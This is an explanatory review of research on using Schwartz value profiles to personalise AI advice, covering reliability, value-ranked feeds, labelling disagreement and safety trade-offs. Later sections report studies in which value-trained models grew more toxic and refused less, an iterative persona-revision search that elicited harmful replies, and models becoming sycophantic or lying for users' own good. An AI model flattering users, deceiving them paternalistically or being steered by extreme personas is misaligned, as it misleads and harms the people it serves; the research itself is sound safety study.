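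Finally, the 75% is an average over people with large and small gaps, but we know Ruth's gap. The next table assumes that differences between two values average zero and have a standard deviation of one point.

| Gap between the two scores | Same order later, if r = 0.5 | Same order later, if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 57% | 62% |
| 1.0 point | 72% | 84% |
| 1.7 points | 84% | 95% |

Ruth's score for personal security is 1.7 points above her score for stimulation and 0.3 above her score for caring. A model can therefore infer fairly confidently that she puts security before novelty, which is the main conflict in the start-up decision. It has much weaker grounds for inferring that she puts her own security before her parents' needs. A claim about her single most important value is even less certain, because that value's score has to stay above eighteen others.

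### Home, work and university

In all of these studies, people answered questions about their lives in general. Testing Schwartz's claim that values hold across settings requires the same person to answer with particular settings in mind.

de Wet, Wetzelhütter and Bacher (2019), in *Revisiting the Trans-situationality of Values in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire*, ran one with 113 sociology students in Austria and South Africa. The students first completed the ordinary PVQ, then filled it in again with their family and home in mind. Two weeks later they answered it for university. The researchers concluded that people have one set of values but that the setting they are thinking about "somewhat" influences how they rank them.

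This modestly supports both sides. The sample was small, and students have less varied lives than people with a job, a mortgage and ageing parents. The timing also complicates the comparison. Students filled in the home version just after the general one, so they may have repeated their answers. They filled in the university version two weeks later, so ordinary retest variation could have made those answers look more different than they were.

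The setting can also affect which values are worth asking about. *What values should an agent align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) compared Schwartz's ten values with lists made for two Dutch policy debates, one on lifting Covid restrictions and one on local energy. To make the lists, two groups of three researchers read citizens' comments, noted the values behind them and merged their notes. The energy lists included "landscape preservation" and "energy independence", which have no direct equivalents in Schwartz's theory.

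Two policy experts rated each list as more useful for its own debate than Schwartz's values. When 72 online workers labelled the values expressed in comments, those using the specific lists found more values and agreed with each other more often, although agreement was low throughout. However, workers rated Schwartz's values as clearer than the energy values.

The experiment tested lists of values, not whether anyone's priorities change between settings. It does suggest that Ruth might find it easier to weigh a permanent contract against interesting colleagues than to weigh security against stimulation. Someone would first have to write a list for career decisions. To write the lists for the policy debates, each reader spent a little over an hour on the comments, and each group then spent almost two hours merging its notes.

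### The person-situation debate

Psychologists have argued for decades about how far a general description of a person applies in a particular situation. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel pointed out that scores on trait questionnaires rarely correlated above about 0.3 with what people did in a specific situation. For example, a child who cheated on a test might be honest at games. Mischel argued that psychologists had overestimated how consistent people are and had paid too little attention to the situations people face.

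Defenders of traits, such as Seymour Epstein, replied that one act is a bad test of a trait, just as one exam question is a bad test of ability. Chance and circumstance affect each act, but they tend to cancel out over many. If a trait correlates with single acts at r, and the acts correlate with each other at c, its correlation with the average of n acts is

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

If a trait correlates at 0.2 with each single act, and the acts correlate at 0.1 with one another, the trait correlates at 0.46 with the average of ten acts and 0.58 with the average of fifty. Mischel's low correlations are therefore compatible with a lasting personality.

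In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) distinguish a "value trait", which is how important something is to a person in general, from a "value state", which is how important it is during a particular activity. To measure states, they asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had just been doing and how much each of nine values had mattered to them while doing it. In their account, someone who values benevolence will be more responsive to situations that call for kindness, but won't act kindly on every occasion.

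Averaging doesn't help much with Ruth's question, because she will decide about this job once. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites typical correlations with specific behaviour of at most about 0.20 for broad traits and 0.47 for a person's stated intention to do it. But asking Ruth whether she intends to take the job would be useless, since she wants help deciding that.

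Using values worded for the specific situation may be a workable compromise. In *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022) related people's general moral values to their self-reported everyday behaviour, such as volunteering and following Covid rules. The general values predicted behaviour poorly, and values worded for the specific context did somewhat better. The researchers give the example of a civil servant who puts fairness before loyalty and refuses to speed up a friend's permit. If that friend and a stranger were drowning, the same person would probably put loyalty first and save the friend.

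Mischel's criticism counts more against predicting what Ruth will do than against advising her. She might take the job because a friend talked her into it and still care most about security. The bigger risk for advice is that her priorities differ between home and work, so De Wet's small study is more relevant here than the much larger literature on behaviour, though the size of the effect is still uncertain.

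### Using a profile without overstating it

Turning scores into types, such as storing Ruth as a "security person", can mislead because her label may change on a retest. Suppose that people's scores for personal security average +0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and that the retest correlation is 0.7. Ruth scored +1.1, so the best estimate of her next score is 0.3 + 0.7 × (1.1 − 0.3), or about +0.9. The estimate is lower than her first score because unusually high scores tend to be partly luck. The 95% range runs from about −0.1 to +1.8, and she has only about a 40% chance of scoring above 1.0 again and keeping the Michigan label "strongly prioritizes".

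A service could give the model this range instead of a label. It might tell the model that Ruth probably cares about security more than most people do, but that it's uncertain whether she ranks security above caring. The model could then ask about her parents before recommending anything. It isn't clear how well models would use this information, since the Michigan researchers tested only definite statements of priority.

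A group's correlation doesn't predict how stable each member's values will be. The Dutch profile correlations ranged from almost complete reversal to a perfect match. Nor does a correlation of 0.7 mean that a profile is "70% accurate". A second questionnaire is the most direct way to find out how stable a particular user's values are, and averaging the two sets of answers reduces the noise. If two tests six weeks apart correlate at 0.75, their average has a reliability of 0.86 by the standard formula for combining tests.

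Retesting also keeps an old profile from being treated as current, though the Dutch results suggest that frequent retesting would mainly reduce noise. A service might reasonably test users twice soon after sign-up, then again every few years or after a major change in their lives. Younger users would need retesting more often. Acquaintances' reports are about as stable as self-reports and could serve as an additional check, but few users would want a chatbot company to question their friends.

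The service could reword the PVQ's instructions for decisions about work, but someone would have to decide which setting a user's question belongs to. Her choice of job, for example, affects her family's income as well as her working day. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that defining a context is a significant challenge.

The easiest remedy is to let Ruth correct the model. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), a study of people who use language models for research, found that they often dealt with misaligned answers by making practical adjustments case by case, and that their willingness and ability to do so varied. A service that relies on corrections would therefore work best for confident users who notice when something is wrong.

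Corrections are also ambiguous. If Ruth writes that she would accept the risk this time, her priorities may have changed, or she may have a reason that applies only to this start-up. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) notes that people can accept short-term compromises while keeping their core values. The service should follow her correction in the current conversation, but ask her before changing the profile it will use for later decisions.

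## Whether people recognise their own values in the result

Ruth can correct a model only if she notices that its answer doesn't fit her values. The Michigan study didn't test whether people notice, because Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose not to ask anyone if the advice suited them. Jahanbakhsh and other colleagues have tested something similar with social media feeds.

### Ranking a feed by values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reordered people's Twitter feeds to match their values. GPT-4o rated each post, including its images and links, from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of Schwartz's nineteen values. A post scored 0 if it contradicted the value or didn't express it. The prompt defined all the values and included two posts that the researchers had rated by hand.

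As in the earlier Alexandria system, the program multiplies each of these ratings by the user's weight for that value, which ranges from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more), and adds the results to get the post's score. It puts the highest-scoring posts first and keeps tied posts in Twitter's order.

Suppose Ruth gives personal security a weight of 1, caring 0.5 and stimulation −0.5. A neighbour's warning about burglaries, rated 5 for security and 2 for caring, scores 5 + 1 = 6. A skydiving video rated 6 for stimulation scores −3. A post about a family moving abroad together, rated 4 for both caring and stimulation, scores 2 − 2 = 0.

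### Picking out the value-ranked feed

In the first experiment, a browser extension collected posts from the "For You" feeds of 141 Americans. Twitter ranks these feeds mainly by how likely people are to click, reply or share. The participants then filled in the PVQ. In each of four rounds, the program ranked the posts by only one of the person's highest-scoring values. Participants saw the top 20 posts in this order beside the top 20 in Twitter's order, without labels, and had to pick the feed that contained more of that value.

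Participants were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About 37% of them got all four rounds right, compared with the 6% expected from guessing.

The question named and defined the value, so participants didn't have to recognise their own priorities. Someone who didn't care about tradition could still have spotted the feed with more of it. The result shows that the labels and the ranking work well enough for readers to see a difference, which any such system needs.

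People recognised some values much more easily than others. They picked the right feed in 90% of the rounds on caring, 69% on personal security and 67% on stimulation, but only 47% on avoiding upsetting people. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that some values are harder to explain, and that Twitter's ranking already favours openness to change, so a feed reranked for it would differ less from the original. Pleasure and stimulation were indeed the most strongly expressed values in the original feeds.

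The second experiment is a better test of whether people recognise what they asked for. It gave 250 people a slider for each value, and the feed reordered itself as they moved them. Some participants could use only between one and five sliders, while others could use all nineteen. Participants then compared two orderings of new posts and tried to pick the one based on their own settings.

| Sliders the person changed | Correct choices | Share who truly recognised the feed, if the rest guessed |
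|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 72.6% | 45% |
| More than one | 61.5% | 23% |
| Everyone together | 63.4% | 27% |

The last column is based on the assumption that a share k of choices reflects real recognition and people guess the rest, which makes the proportion correct k + (1 − k)/2. Under that assumption, fewer than one choice in four would reflect real recognition when more than one value is involved.

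People recognised their values less often when they had changed several sliders rather than one, but changing more than that made no significant further difference. Those who could move all nineteen were still right 61% of the time. The researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, after their planned test did not find a steady decline, so it needs repeating. Readers may find it hard to keep several values in mind. The scoring could also contribute, because when somebody raises many weights, posts that express a little of everything move up and no single value stands out.

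Twitter's ordering was a fairly demanding comparison. A smaller check with 69 people used a random shuffle of the same posts instead, and participants who had all nineteen sliders chose correctly 69% of the time.

### How different the new feeds were

The researchers compared the two orderings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of post pairs that both feeds put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average for the 47 people with all nineteen sliders was 0.06, so, ignoring ties, about 53% of pairs kept their order and 47% swapped. Individual scores ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

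A tau of about 0 isn't enough to support Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' conclusion that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. A random shuffle would give about the same tau, so the result shows only that the new order is different, not that it is better. Twitter had already picked the posts that both feeds drew on, and that choice may reflect users' values even if the order doesn't.

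Posts about openness to change and other people's welfare rose most, while those expressing self-enhancement or conservation rose much less. The study measured whether people could identify their feed, but it did not measure whether they preferred to read it.

### Questionnaires and direct controls

The same 47 people had filled in the PVQ, so the researchers could compare their slider settings with their PVQ answers. The two were positively correlated for 94% of them, but the average correlation was only 0.39. People who ranked a value highly in life tended to turn it up in the feed, but there were many exceptions.

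Part of the gap must be noise, since each correlation is calculated from nineteen values and the PVQ measures each value with three items. But 13 other people who thought aloud while using the sliders gave reasons for departing from their values. One cared about nature but still turned its slider down, because Twitter users would "amplify the worst part of it". Another raised achievement to see more posts about AI. Several used Twitter mainly for work and found the value controls less relevant for that.

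These people were using the sliders to show what they wanted from a particular product, whereas the PVQ measures what matters to someone in life. Ruth could rank security first and still want a chatbot to argue for the start-up, because she knows that she tends to talk herself out of things. She could record that wish with a slider but not in a questionnaire about her life.

Sliders have their own weaknesses as a way of learning what somebody wants. They let a user turn everything up, whereas centred PVQ scores force a ranking. They also mix values with interests. If a company used the weights from the second example above for career advice, its model would treat an interest in AI as a desire for success. Finally, people need to see what a slider does. A feed reorders at once, but Ruth would have to read several versions of the same advice to learn the effect of a small change.

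The two experiments can't show which method is better, because the 76.1% with the questionnaire and the 72.6% with one slider come from different tasks. The first task named a value at full weight, while slider users could choose a weak or negative one. A fair comparison would build two feeds for the same person, one from each method, and ask which they preferred. For advice, a system could sensibly combine the methods by starting from the questionnaire and letting the user adjust the result for each decision.

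### People see different values in the same text

Every step so far relies on GPT-4o's labels, and people disagree about the right labels. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly 5,211 Twitter posts expressed each of the nineteen values. After some training and a short test of whether they understood the task, each person rated 30 posts. A typical post had six raters.

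One post was about an American football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher after a team drafted him. Two raters interpreted the post differently, though neither had misread it. One thought it was about gratitude to people who inspire us, which the researchers interpreted as dependability and caring. The other wrote that it was about the player's success.

The researchers measured agreement by the rank correlation between two sets of nineteen ratings for the same post, averaged over posts.

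| A person's ratings compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person's ratings | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
| The personalised system | 0.334 |

Epstein and colleagues warn that these correlations understate agreement. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are 0 and small differences change the ranking. If two people each see a single value in a post but choose different ones, they agree on seventeen of the nineteen values, but their correlation is about −0.05. If both see no values, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the researchers have to leave the pair out. Comparing rows is more informative than looking at the size of any one figure.

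On a simpler measure, individuals' ratings differed from the consensus by an average of 1.1 points on the 0 to 6 scale, and the trained model's differed by 0.8. People differed most on caring, humility and dependability, and least on personal security, probably in large part because few posts expressed it.

Jahanbakhsh's team checked GPT-4o's labels for the feeds on many of the same posts and found them slightly closer to the consensus than a typical person's labels. This is consistent with the table's first row, because a model can be close to the average rating and still rank the values differently from any particular reader.

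Some of the disagreement was related to people's own values. For eight of the nineteen values, including personal security, stimulation and achievement, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post. The researchers suggest that people project their values onto what they read. If so, Ruth may see a threat to her security in a message that Daniel reads as an invitation.

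### What personalised labelling gained

To adapt the labels to individuals, the researchers first needed questions that would reveal how people differ. They had 51 people rate the same 30 posts, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in their disagreements. Twenty-five patterns accounted for 86% of the variation. For each pattern, they picked the pair of post and value that showed it most clearly, which gave them 25 short calibration questions.

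The researchers then used a separate model for each value to predict how a person would rate a new post, based on that person's 25 answers and the trained GPT-4o's ratings of the post. This raised the correlation to 0.334, which they describe as a 66% improvement on agreement between two people.

Most of that improvement came from training GPT-4o on the consensus, which raised the correlation from 0.165 to 0.294. Adding people's personal answers raised it by another 0.04. People can also be expected to agree with a good average more than with each other, because averaging cancels out most of the quirks in individual ratings.

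The gain might be even smaller for a newcomer. The system was tested on new posts, but it had already learned from the same people's ratings of other posts. Twenty-five answers are almost enough to identify someone, so the system may partly have learned the habits of these particular raters. A test on new people would show how much the calibration questions help by themselves.

### The right profile and the wrong question

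Personalised advice can therefore fail even if the profile is perfect. The Michigan system, for example, uses the same relevance ratings for everyone. Suppose Daniel's centred scores are +1.2 for stimulation, +1.0 for achievement and +0.9 for dependability. The table shows what happens if he sees joining the start-up mainly as leaving his team in the middle of a project.

| Value | Daniel's score | Relevance according to the model | Product | Relevance according to Daniel | Product |
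|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | +1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Achievement | +1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dependability | +0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The system would write for someone who wants novelty and success, but Daniel is torn between novelty and loyalty. Retesting his values wouldn't reveal the mistake, because his scores are correct.

It's uncertain how often this would happen. Epstein and colleagues asked people about strangers' posts, which often lack context, rather than about their own dilemmas. A long message from Daniel might make his loyalty clear. But people often leave out what seems obvious to them, and a model can fill the gap only with what such a question usually involves. The model could ask Daniel what makes the decision hard before choosing values, which would probably be more useful than 25 questions about other people's posts.

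### From ranking posts to writing answers

The labelling problem also affects advice, since a model that writes for Ruth still has to judge which values a text or question involves. The difficulty of recognising several values at once probably affects advice too, which gives some support to the decision to give the Michigan system only two targets.

Other parts of the feed experiments apply less well to language models. A few wrong labels do little harm in a feed of twenty posts, but an answer usually makes only one recommendation, so a single error matters more. Ranking can only promote what other people have written, and a user who wants more posts about humility may find hardly any. A language model can write new text to fit the user's value profile, including bad arguments for those values. Participants also compared two feeds side by side, while a chatbot user normally sees only one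 answer.

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) directly tested whether people recognise their own values in a model's written answers. They had 20 people in their twenties chat with a bot for about a month and fill in the PVQ. A language model then answered five questions as if it were the participant, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society. Participants had written three of the questions themselves. They rated the answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") without knowing what each answer was based on.

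| Basis of the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| PVQ scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite of the person | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

People mostly accepted answers based on their nineteen questionnaire scores as their own, almost as readily as answers based on a month of conversation. This is encouraging for questionnaires, although the sample was small and came from the researchers' networks. The ratings also combine opinion with style, and some participants said they agreed with an answer but would never have put it that way.

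Answers based on random values still scored about the middle of the scale, partly because some participants found them pleasant or general enough to suit anybody. A service that asked Ruth "does this sound like you?" would therefore need to compare her rating with her rating of a generic answer. Speaking as Ruth is also easier than advising her, because the model doesn't have to work out which job would serve her better.

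### Recognising an answer and benefiting from it

People can also come to recognise themselves in a description that contradicts their own earlier answers. One participant in Yun and colleagues' study had rated the importance of his country's security and stability at 5 out of 6. The model, which filled in the same questionnaire from his chats, gave it 2 because he had never mentioned the subject. After reading the model's explanation, he decided that it was right. He may have learned something about himself, but the researchers think it more likely that he deferred to a fluent argument based only on his silence.

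Even accurate personalisation may not make advice more helpful. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot used a summary of a long survey about the person's life and psychology. For another, it used notes from earlier sessions, and for a third, it had no personal information. The survey summaries were much broader than value profiles.

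Both personalised groups rated their chatbot as more tailored to them than the third group did, by 0.67 standard deviations with notes and 0.79 with the survey, but no more useful, competent or appropriate. After the first session they were also less inclined than the third group to follow its advice, by about 0.4 standard deviations, though the gap narrowed over the week. The group with notes was nearly as reluctant on the first day, before any notes existed, so discomfort at being known too well may have contributed but can't be the whole explanation. The instruction to personalise may have made the advice worse in some other way.

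People can also find advice useful without being better off for it. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier trial, led by Hannah Kirk, in which giving a chatbot access to past conversations had no effect on people's social and emotional health, although it made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend. To find out whether value profiles help, researchers would have to follow people like Ruth for a year or so after their decisions and compare them with people who received ordinary advice.

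## How far a model should follow one person's values

Even if value profiles help their users, a developer still has to decide what a model should do when acting on a user's values would harm someone. Ruth's wish for a steady income harms nobody, but another user may rank power first and want help humiliating a colleague.

### Does fitting a model to values make it less safe?

In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 154 versions of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, each on a different Schwartz profile. Fourteen profiles were artificial extremes that gave the top rating to one value or one higher-order group of values and the bottom rating to everything else. The other 140 came from the ten European Social Survey respondents closest to each extreme. They trained each model first to write arguments that fitted its profile, then to agree or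 disagree with statements as the profile implied.

The researchers gave the models 3,000 sentence openings that tend to produce toxic text and 17,700 that use disfavoured terms for groups of people. They compared the results with those from the original model and from versions trained for other purposes.

| Version of Llama 2 | Toxic continuations | Negative about the group |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 17.0% | 7.6% |
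| Value profile in the prompt only | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Trained on a value profile (average of 154) | 30.9% | 18.5% |
| Trained to summarise dialogues | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Trained to correct grammar | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Trained to follow instructions (two datasets) | 4.9%, 5.9% | 15.9%, 15.5% |

Only training on values raised toxicity substantially, even though the training arguments were hardly toxic. An automatic filter gave only five of more than 8,000 arguments a score above 50%. The second column is weaker evidence against value training, because every kind of extra training made the model more negative about groups, and training on dialogue summaries had the largest effect. Putting the profile in the prompt left toxicity almost unchanged, which is reassuring for services that would personalise advice that way.

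Choi and colleagues gave the 154 models harmful requests in 25 categories to find out which values were associated with which harms. Models trained to value hedonism gave more harmful answers about sexual content and physical harm. Those trained to value power produced more hate speech and discrimination, but less deception, violence and invasion of privacy. Achievement was associated with less hate speech.

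The researchers relate these links to psychological studies of people, but some of their explanations look improvised. They suggest that power was linked to less violence because the arguments for power in the training data are often arguments for preventing violence. Few people would have predicted that harmful answers about deception would rise with universalism, the value of caring about everyone's welfare. With ten values and 25 categories, there are 250 possible links, so some will look strong by chance.

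Telling the value-trained models to disregard the linked value made them safer. On a scale from 1 to 5, the harmfulness of their answers about deception fell from 3.43 to 2.69 when the prompt told them to disregard universalism. A general safety instruction lowered it to 2.91, and both together lowered it to 2.54. But the researchers didn't try telling the models to disregard an unrelated value, so the instruction may have worked for some other reason. In three newer models without value training, the general safety instruction did better than the instruction to disregard a value in seven of nine comparisons. It is also more practical, because a service can hardly tell a model to disregard universalism when the user ranks it first.

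In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) use "values" to mean qualities of a chatbot's replies, such as empathy or humour, rather than a person's goals. They took pairs of replies from existing collections of ranked replies, choosing pairs in which only one reply expressed a given quality, and trained eight open models to prefer that reply. They did this for fifteen qualities and also told the models in the prompt to express the quality.

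They then gave the models 500 harmful instructions. Models trained for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more often than the originals, while those trained for violence or deception refused less often. Training for creativity lowered refusals the most. However, that comparison understates the harm of the openly bad qualities, because the training barely instilled them. At the usual training setting, only about 3% of replies from the violence models expressed violence, while 22% from the creativity models expressed creativity. Still, a developer can't assume that training for a harmless-sounding value is safe. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) proposes looking for such side effects by checking how a model's judgements of actions in concrete scenes shift across all ten of Schwartz's values, not just the intended one.

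### When a persona turns harmful

Many chatbots let users describe a character, or persona, for the model to adopt. In *When Personas Become Harmful*, Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026) tested personas built around Schwartz's values. They began with short descriptions in the style of the PVQ, such as one of a man who tries hard to do what his religion requires, and paired them with about 11,700 controversial topics from a debate site and the news.

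These first descriptions usually didn't produce anything harmful, so the researchers had a second model revise the topics and personas, typically over about four rounds. By the end, GPT-4o-mini had given a harmful reply on 47% of the debate topics and 55% of the news topics. Some of the final personas were far more extreme than any questionnaire result. One commanded a paramilitary group and regarded compromise as betrayal. The percentages therefore reflect a determined search for harmful replies and greatly overstate the risk from a profile like Ruth's.

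Personas built on power and tradition produced harmful replies most reliably, and those built on universalism, stimulation and self-direction did so less reliably. Three human annotators agreed with 93% of the automatic "harmful" labels in a small sample. They also judged 24% of the persona replies that the automatic check had labelled safe to be harmful, so the check probably missed some harm.

To reduce the harm, the researchers had a model rewrite the bad replies to follow UNESCO's principles of global citizenship, such as human rights and respect for diversity. They then trained five open models on the rewritten replies. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

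| Model | Harm without persona | Harm with persona | Harm after training | Match to persona before training | Match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

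Training made the answers considerably less harmful, and only Qwen3 14B became much worse at matching the persona. The rewriting worked because expressing a value rarely requires the harmful part of an answer. Shen and colleagues give the example of a religious traditionalist who opposes same-sex marriage. A model can argue his position without demeaning gay people. If it refused to argue that position, or represented him as supporting same-sex marriage, it would be dismissing a view he is entitled to hold.

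The researchers also built a version in which the user sets safety and fidelity to the persona, each on a scale from 1 to 5. This makes the trade-off visible but doesn't settle who should control the safety setting. They suggest that whoever runs the service could fix it at a medium or high level.

### The case for following the individual

Ruth will live with the consequences of her choice of job, so she has a strong claim to decide which goals it should serve. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, count this kind of control among the main benefits of personalised models. They add that this control depends on how power is divided between the user and the system, and on how well the service protects the user's data.

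A model that doesn't follow Ruth's values is rarely neutral. Kirk and colleagues describe a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which a few paid raters shape a model for everyone. Five contractors supplied half of the feedback for one early OpenAI system, and about twenty workers supplied 80% of the feedback for one of Anthropic's.

People can also disagree about how to live without either side making a mistake. Even if Ruth and Daniel knew everything about the start-up's prospects, she might still stay and he might join. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, accept this, although their paper argues against fitting AI to people's preferences in general. They would let a model adapt its recommendations when no external test shows that one side is plainly right and neither side requires the model to be inaccurate, incompetent, dishonest or unlawful. They think most everyday disagreements meet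 these conditions. They call it incompetent to give someone who puts family first career advice that assumes individualist values.

Many of the benefits that Kirk and colleagues list come with a related risk.

| Benefit | Related risk |
|---|---|
| The model is more useful to its user | Over-reliance, and confirmation of the user's biases |
| The user has more control | The system makes assumptions about people that they never agreed to |
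| The user feels understood | The user treats the program as a person and confides too much |
| The model represents more worldviews | People drift apart into separate echo chambers |
| The model serves people whom general models serve badly | People who can't afford or use the service fall behind |

They also warn of malicious use, including attempts by others to persuade people by exploiting their values.

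### What people value and what they would endorse

The PVQ can show that Ruth puts security first, but not whether she is glad that she does. Perhaps her parents lost their house when she was ten, and she wishes the memory affected her less. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a "second-order desire". If Ruth wishes she cared less about security, advice that follows her scores closely will strengthen a motive she doesn't want.

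Kazeev and Phan make a broader version of this objection. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but they tend to reward agreement when they rate individual replies. They also say they want to be well, then stay up watching videos. A model that learns from people's choices in the moment will therefore learn things they would reject on reflection. This counts more against learning from clicks and ratings than against using a questionnaire, since people answering the PVQ at least report what is important to them. But stated priorities also adapt to circumstances. Kazeev and Phan describe tolerance of favouritism in some countries as a rational response to bad institutions, and a high security score might likewise reflect a lack of unemployment insurance.

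A service could deal with much of this by showing Ruth her main values and asking which ones she wants it to act on. That is better than having the model guess what she would endorse on reflection. If it guessed, the model could justify almost any advice on the grounds that Ruth would agree after more thought, and she could not prove it wrong.

Training a model on how people's lives turn out, instead of on their approval, creates a similar danger. Kazeev and Phan favour this training but warn that the model might learn to lie for people's own good. For example, overstating how well a treatment works can make patients more likely to keep taking it. They call sycophancy and paternalism "mirror images" because both involve deceiving people, whether to win their approval or to get a good result. They propose making honesty a limit that no benefit to the user can outweigh. The model could still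 choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor does.

### Other people bear some of the costs

Suppose Martin's profile puts tradition and conformity to rules first. A university in another city has offered his 22-year-old sister Lena a place, and their father forbids her to go. Martin asks a chatbot how to make her obey. Respect for his autonomy is a poor reason to help him, because the decision is about Lena's life.

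The Michigan formula would handle this case badly. Self-direction is relevant to the question and Martin scores low on it, so the program would probably list it among the values that the model should give less weight. But Martin's score only shows that he doesn't much want independence for himself, not how much Lena wants hers or how much weight her wishes deserve. His scores for caring and tolerance wouldn't solve the problem either, because they measure how much he cares about other people, and Lena's claim to run her own life doesn't depend on that.

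Defenders of representing each user's own values can reply that human advisers also work for one person at a time. A lawyer pursues the client's goals, not a balance of everybody's, and professional rules protect the people on the other side. This is a good reply, but it works only if the model also has rules that protect other people.

### Agreement, challenge and sycophancy

A model can follow someone's values without agreeing with everything they believe. If Ruth wants security and her employer is failing, the model has to warn her rather than sycophantically tell her what she hopes to hear.

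Arora and colleagues measured fourteen kinds of human-like behaviour and found that, averaged over eight models, training and prompting for any of fifteen qualities made replies more empathetic and more validating. Even the models trained for violence and deception showed this pattern, which suggests that the cause was something common to all the training data or prompts rather than the individual qualities. The researchers compared the new models only with the originals. To isolate the effect of the values, they would also need models given the same training without a target value.

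More validation could harm users. Arora and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained several models to be warmer and found that they became more sycophantic and made more errors on general-knowledge and medical questions. In other experiments they cite, sycophancy made users' views more extreme (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) and made users less inclined towards prosocial behaviour and more dependent on AI (Cheng and colleagues, 2026). None of these studies used value profiles, so they show what could go wrong if personalised advice turns into flattery, but they don't show that it usually does.

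A profile might also entrench a person's values without any flattery. Kirk and colleagues worry that personalised models will make people behave more and more like their past selves, as recommendation systems can. Suppose Ruth asks for advice on ten decisions and the model recommends the cautious option each time. If acting on a value strengthens it, as Lake and colleagues suggest, her security score may be higher at the next test. The increase would look like evidence that the first profile was right, and the model would then give her even more cautious advice.

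One remedy is for the model to present the opposing value as well, which is easy to identify from Schwartz's circle. For Ruth, it is stimulation or self-direction. The model could recommend that she stay, then describe what she would give up and what would have to change for the start-up to be the better choice. Kirk and colleagues allow for a rule that even personalised models must show several viewpoints on contentious topics. Kazeev and Phan also want models to show the range of reasonable views on legitimate trade-offs, which is the Overton pluralism described earlier.

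But a model that always did this at length would give Ruth and Daniel nearly the same answer, and neither would gain much from having a profile. It might also treat them unequally, because the models in the Delft experiment leaned towards self-direction by default. A reply meant to be balanced could push Ruth away from her priorities while barely challenging Daniel's. A sensible compromise would be to correct factual mistakes for everyone, and to argue for the opposing value mainly when a decision is hard to reverse or the user asks for the other side.

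### Three proposals for a common floor

A common floor is a set of limits that no user's values may override. The proposals below differ in which limits they include and who chooses them.

Kirk and colleagues divide the rules into three tiers. The first contains fixed restrictions on content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material and threats of violence. The model's supplier must enforce these. The second contains restrictions and requirements that the supplier, or a business building an application on the model, chooses to add. The third contains users' own preferences. No tier may override the ones above it, so a user can ask for a rude chatbot only if the companies haven't ruled that out.

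This tiered approach makes clear who is responsible for each rule, but it leaves most of the difficult decisions to companies. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out which principles should determine what belongs in each tier, beyond what the law already forbids. A company could also ask the public to help write its second tier, as Anthropic did with its constitution experiment.

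Kazeev and Phan propose a more substantive minimum standard. They argue that a model should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but must stay factually accurate, honest and lawful. Within those limits, it can adapt its language and manners to local custom and its recommendations to legitimate differences in values. It must not treat bribery as acceptable, even if bribery is common where the user lives. If the model can't help without breaking a limit, it can refuse.

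One objection to these minimum standards is that they reflect Western ideas. Defenders reply that each standard is tested against something other than popular opinion. For instance, they check a claim's accuracy against reality and judge the competence of advice by its results. They concede that choosing such standards is itself part of a tradition.

More seriously, none of the four parts directly protects other people. Kazeev and Phan give support for physically punishing children as an example of a widespread view that AI shouldn't endorse, but note that such punishment is lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. Competence doesn't clearly exclude it either, because they measure competence against the user's own goal, which might be an obedient child. They say safety limits on lawful but harmful answers should remain, so their floor needs another rule, which they haven't spelled out.

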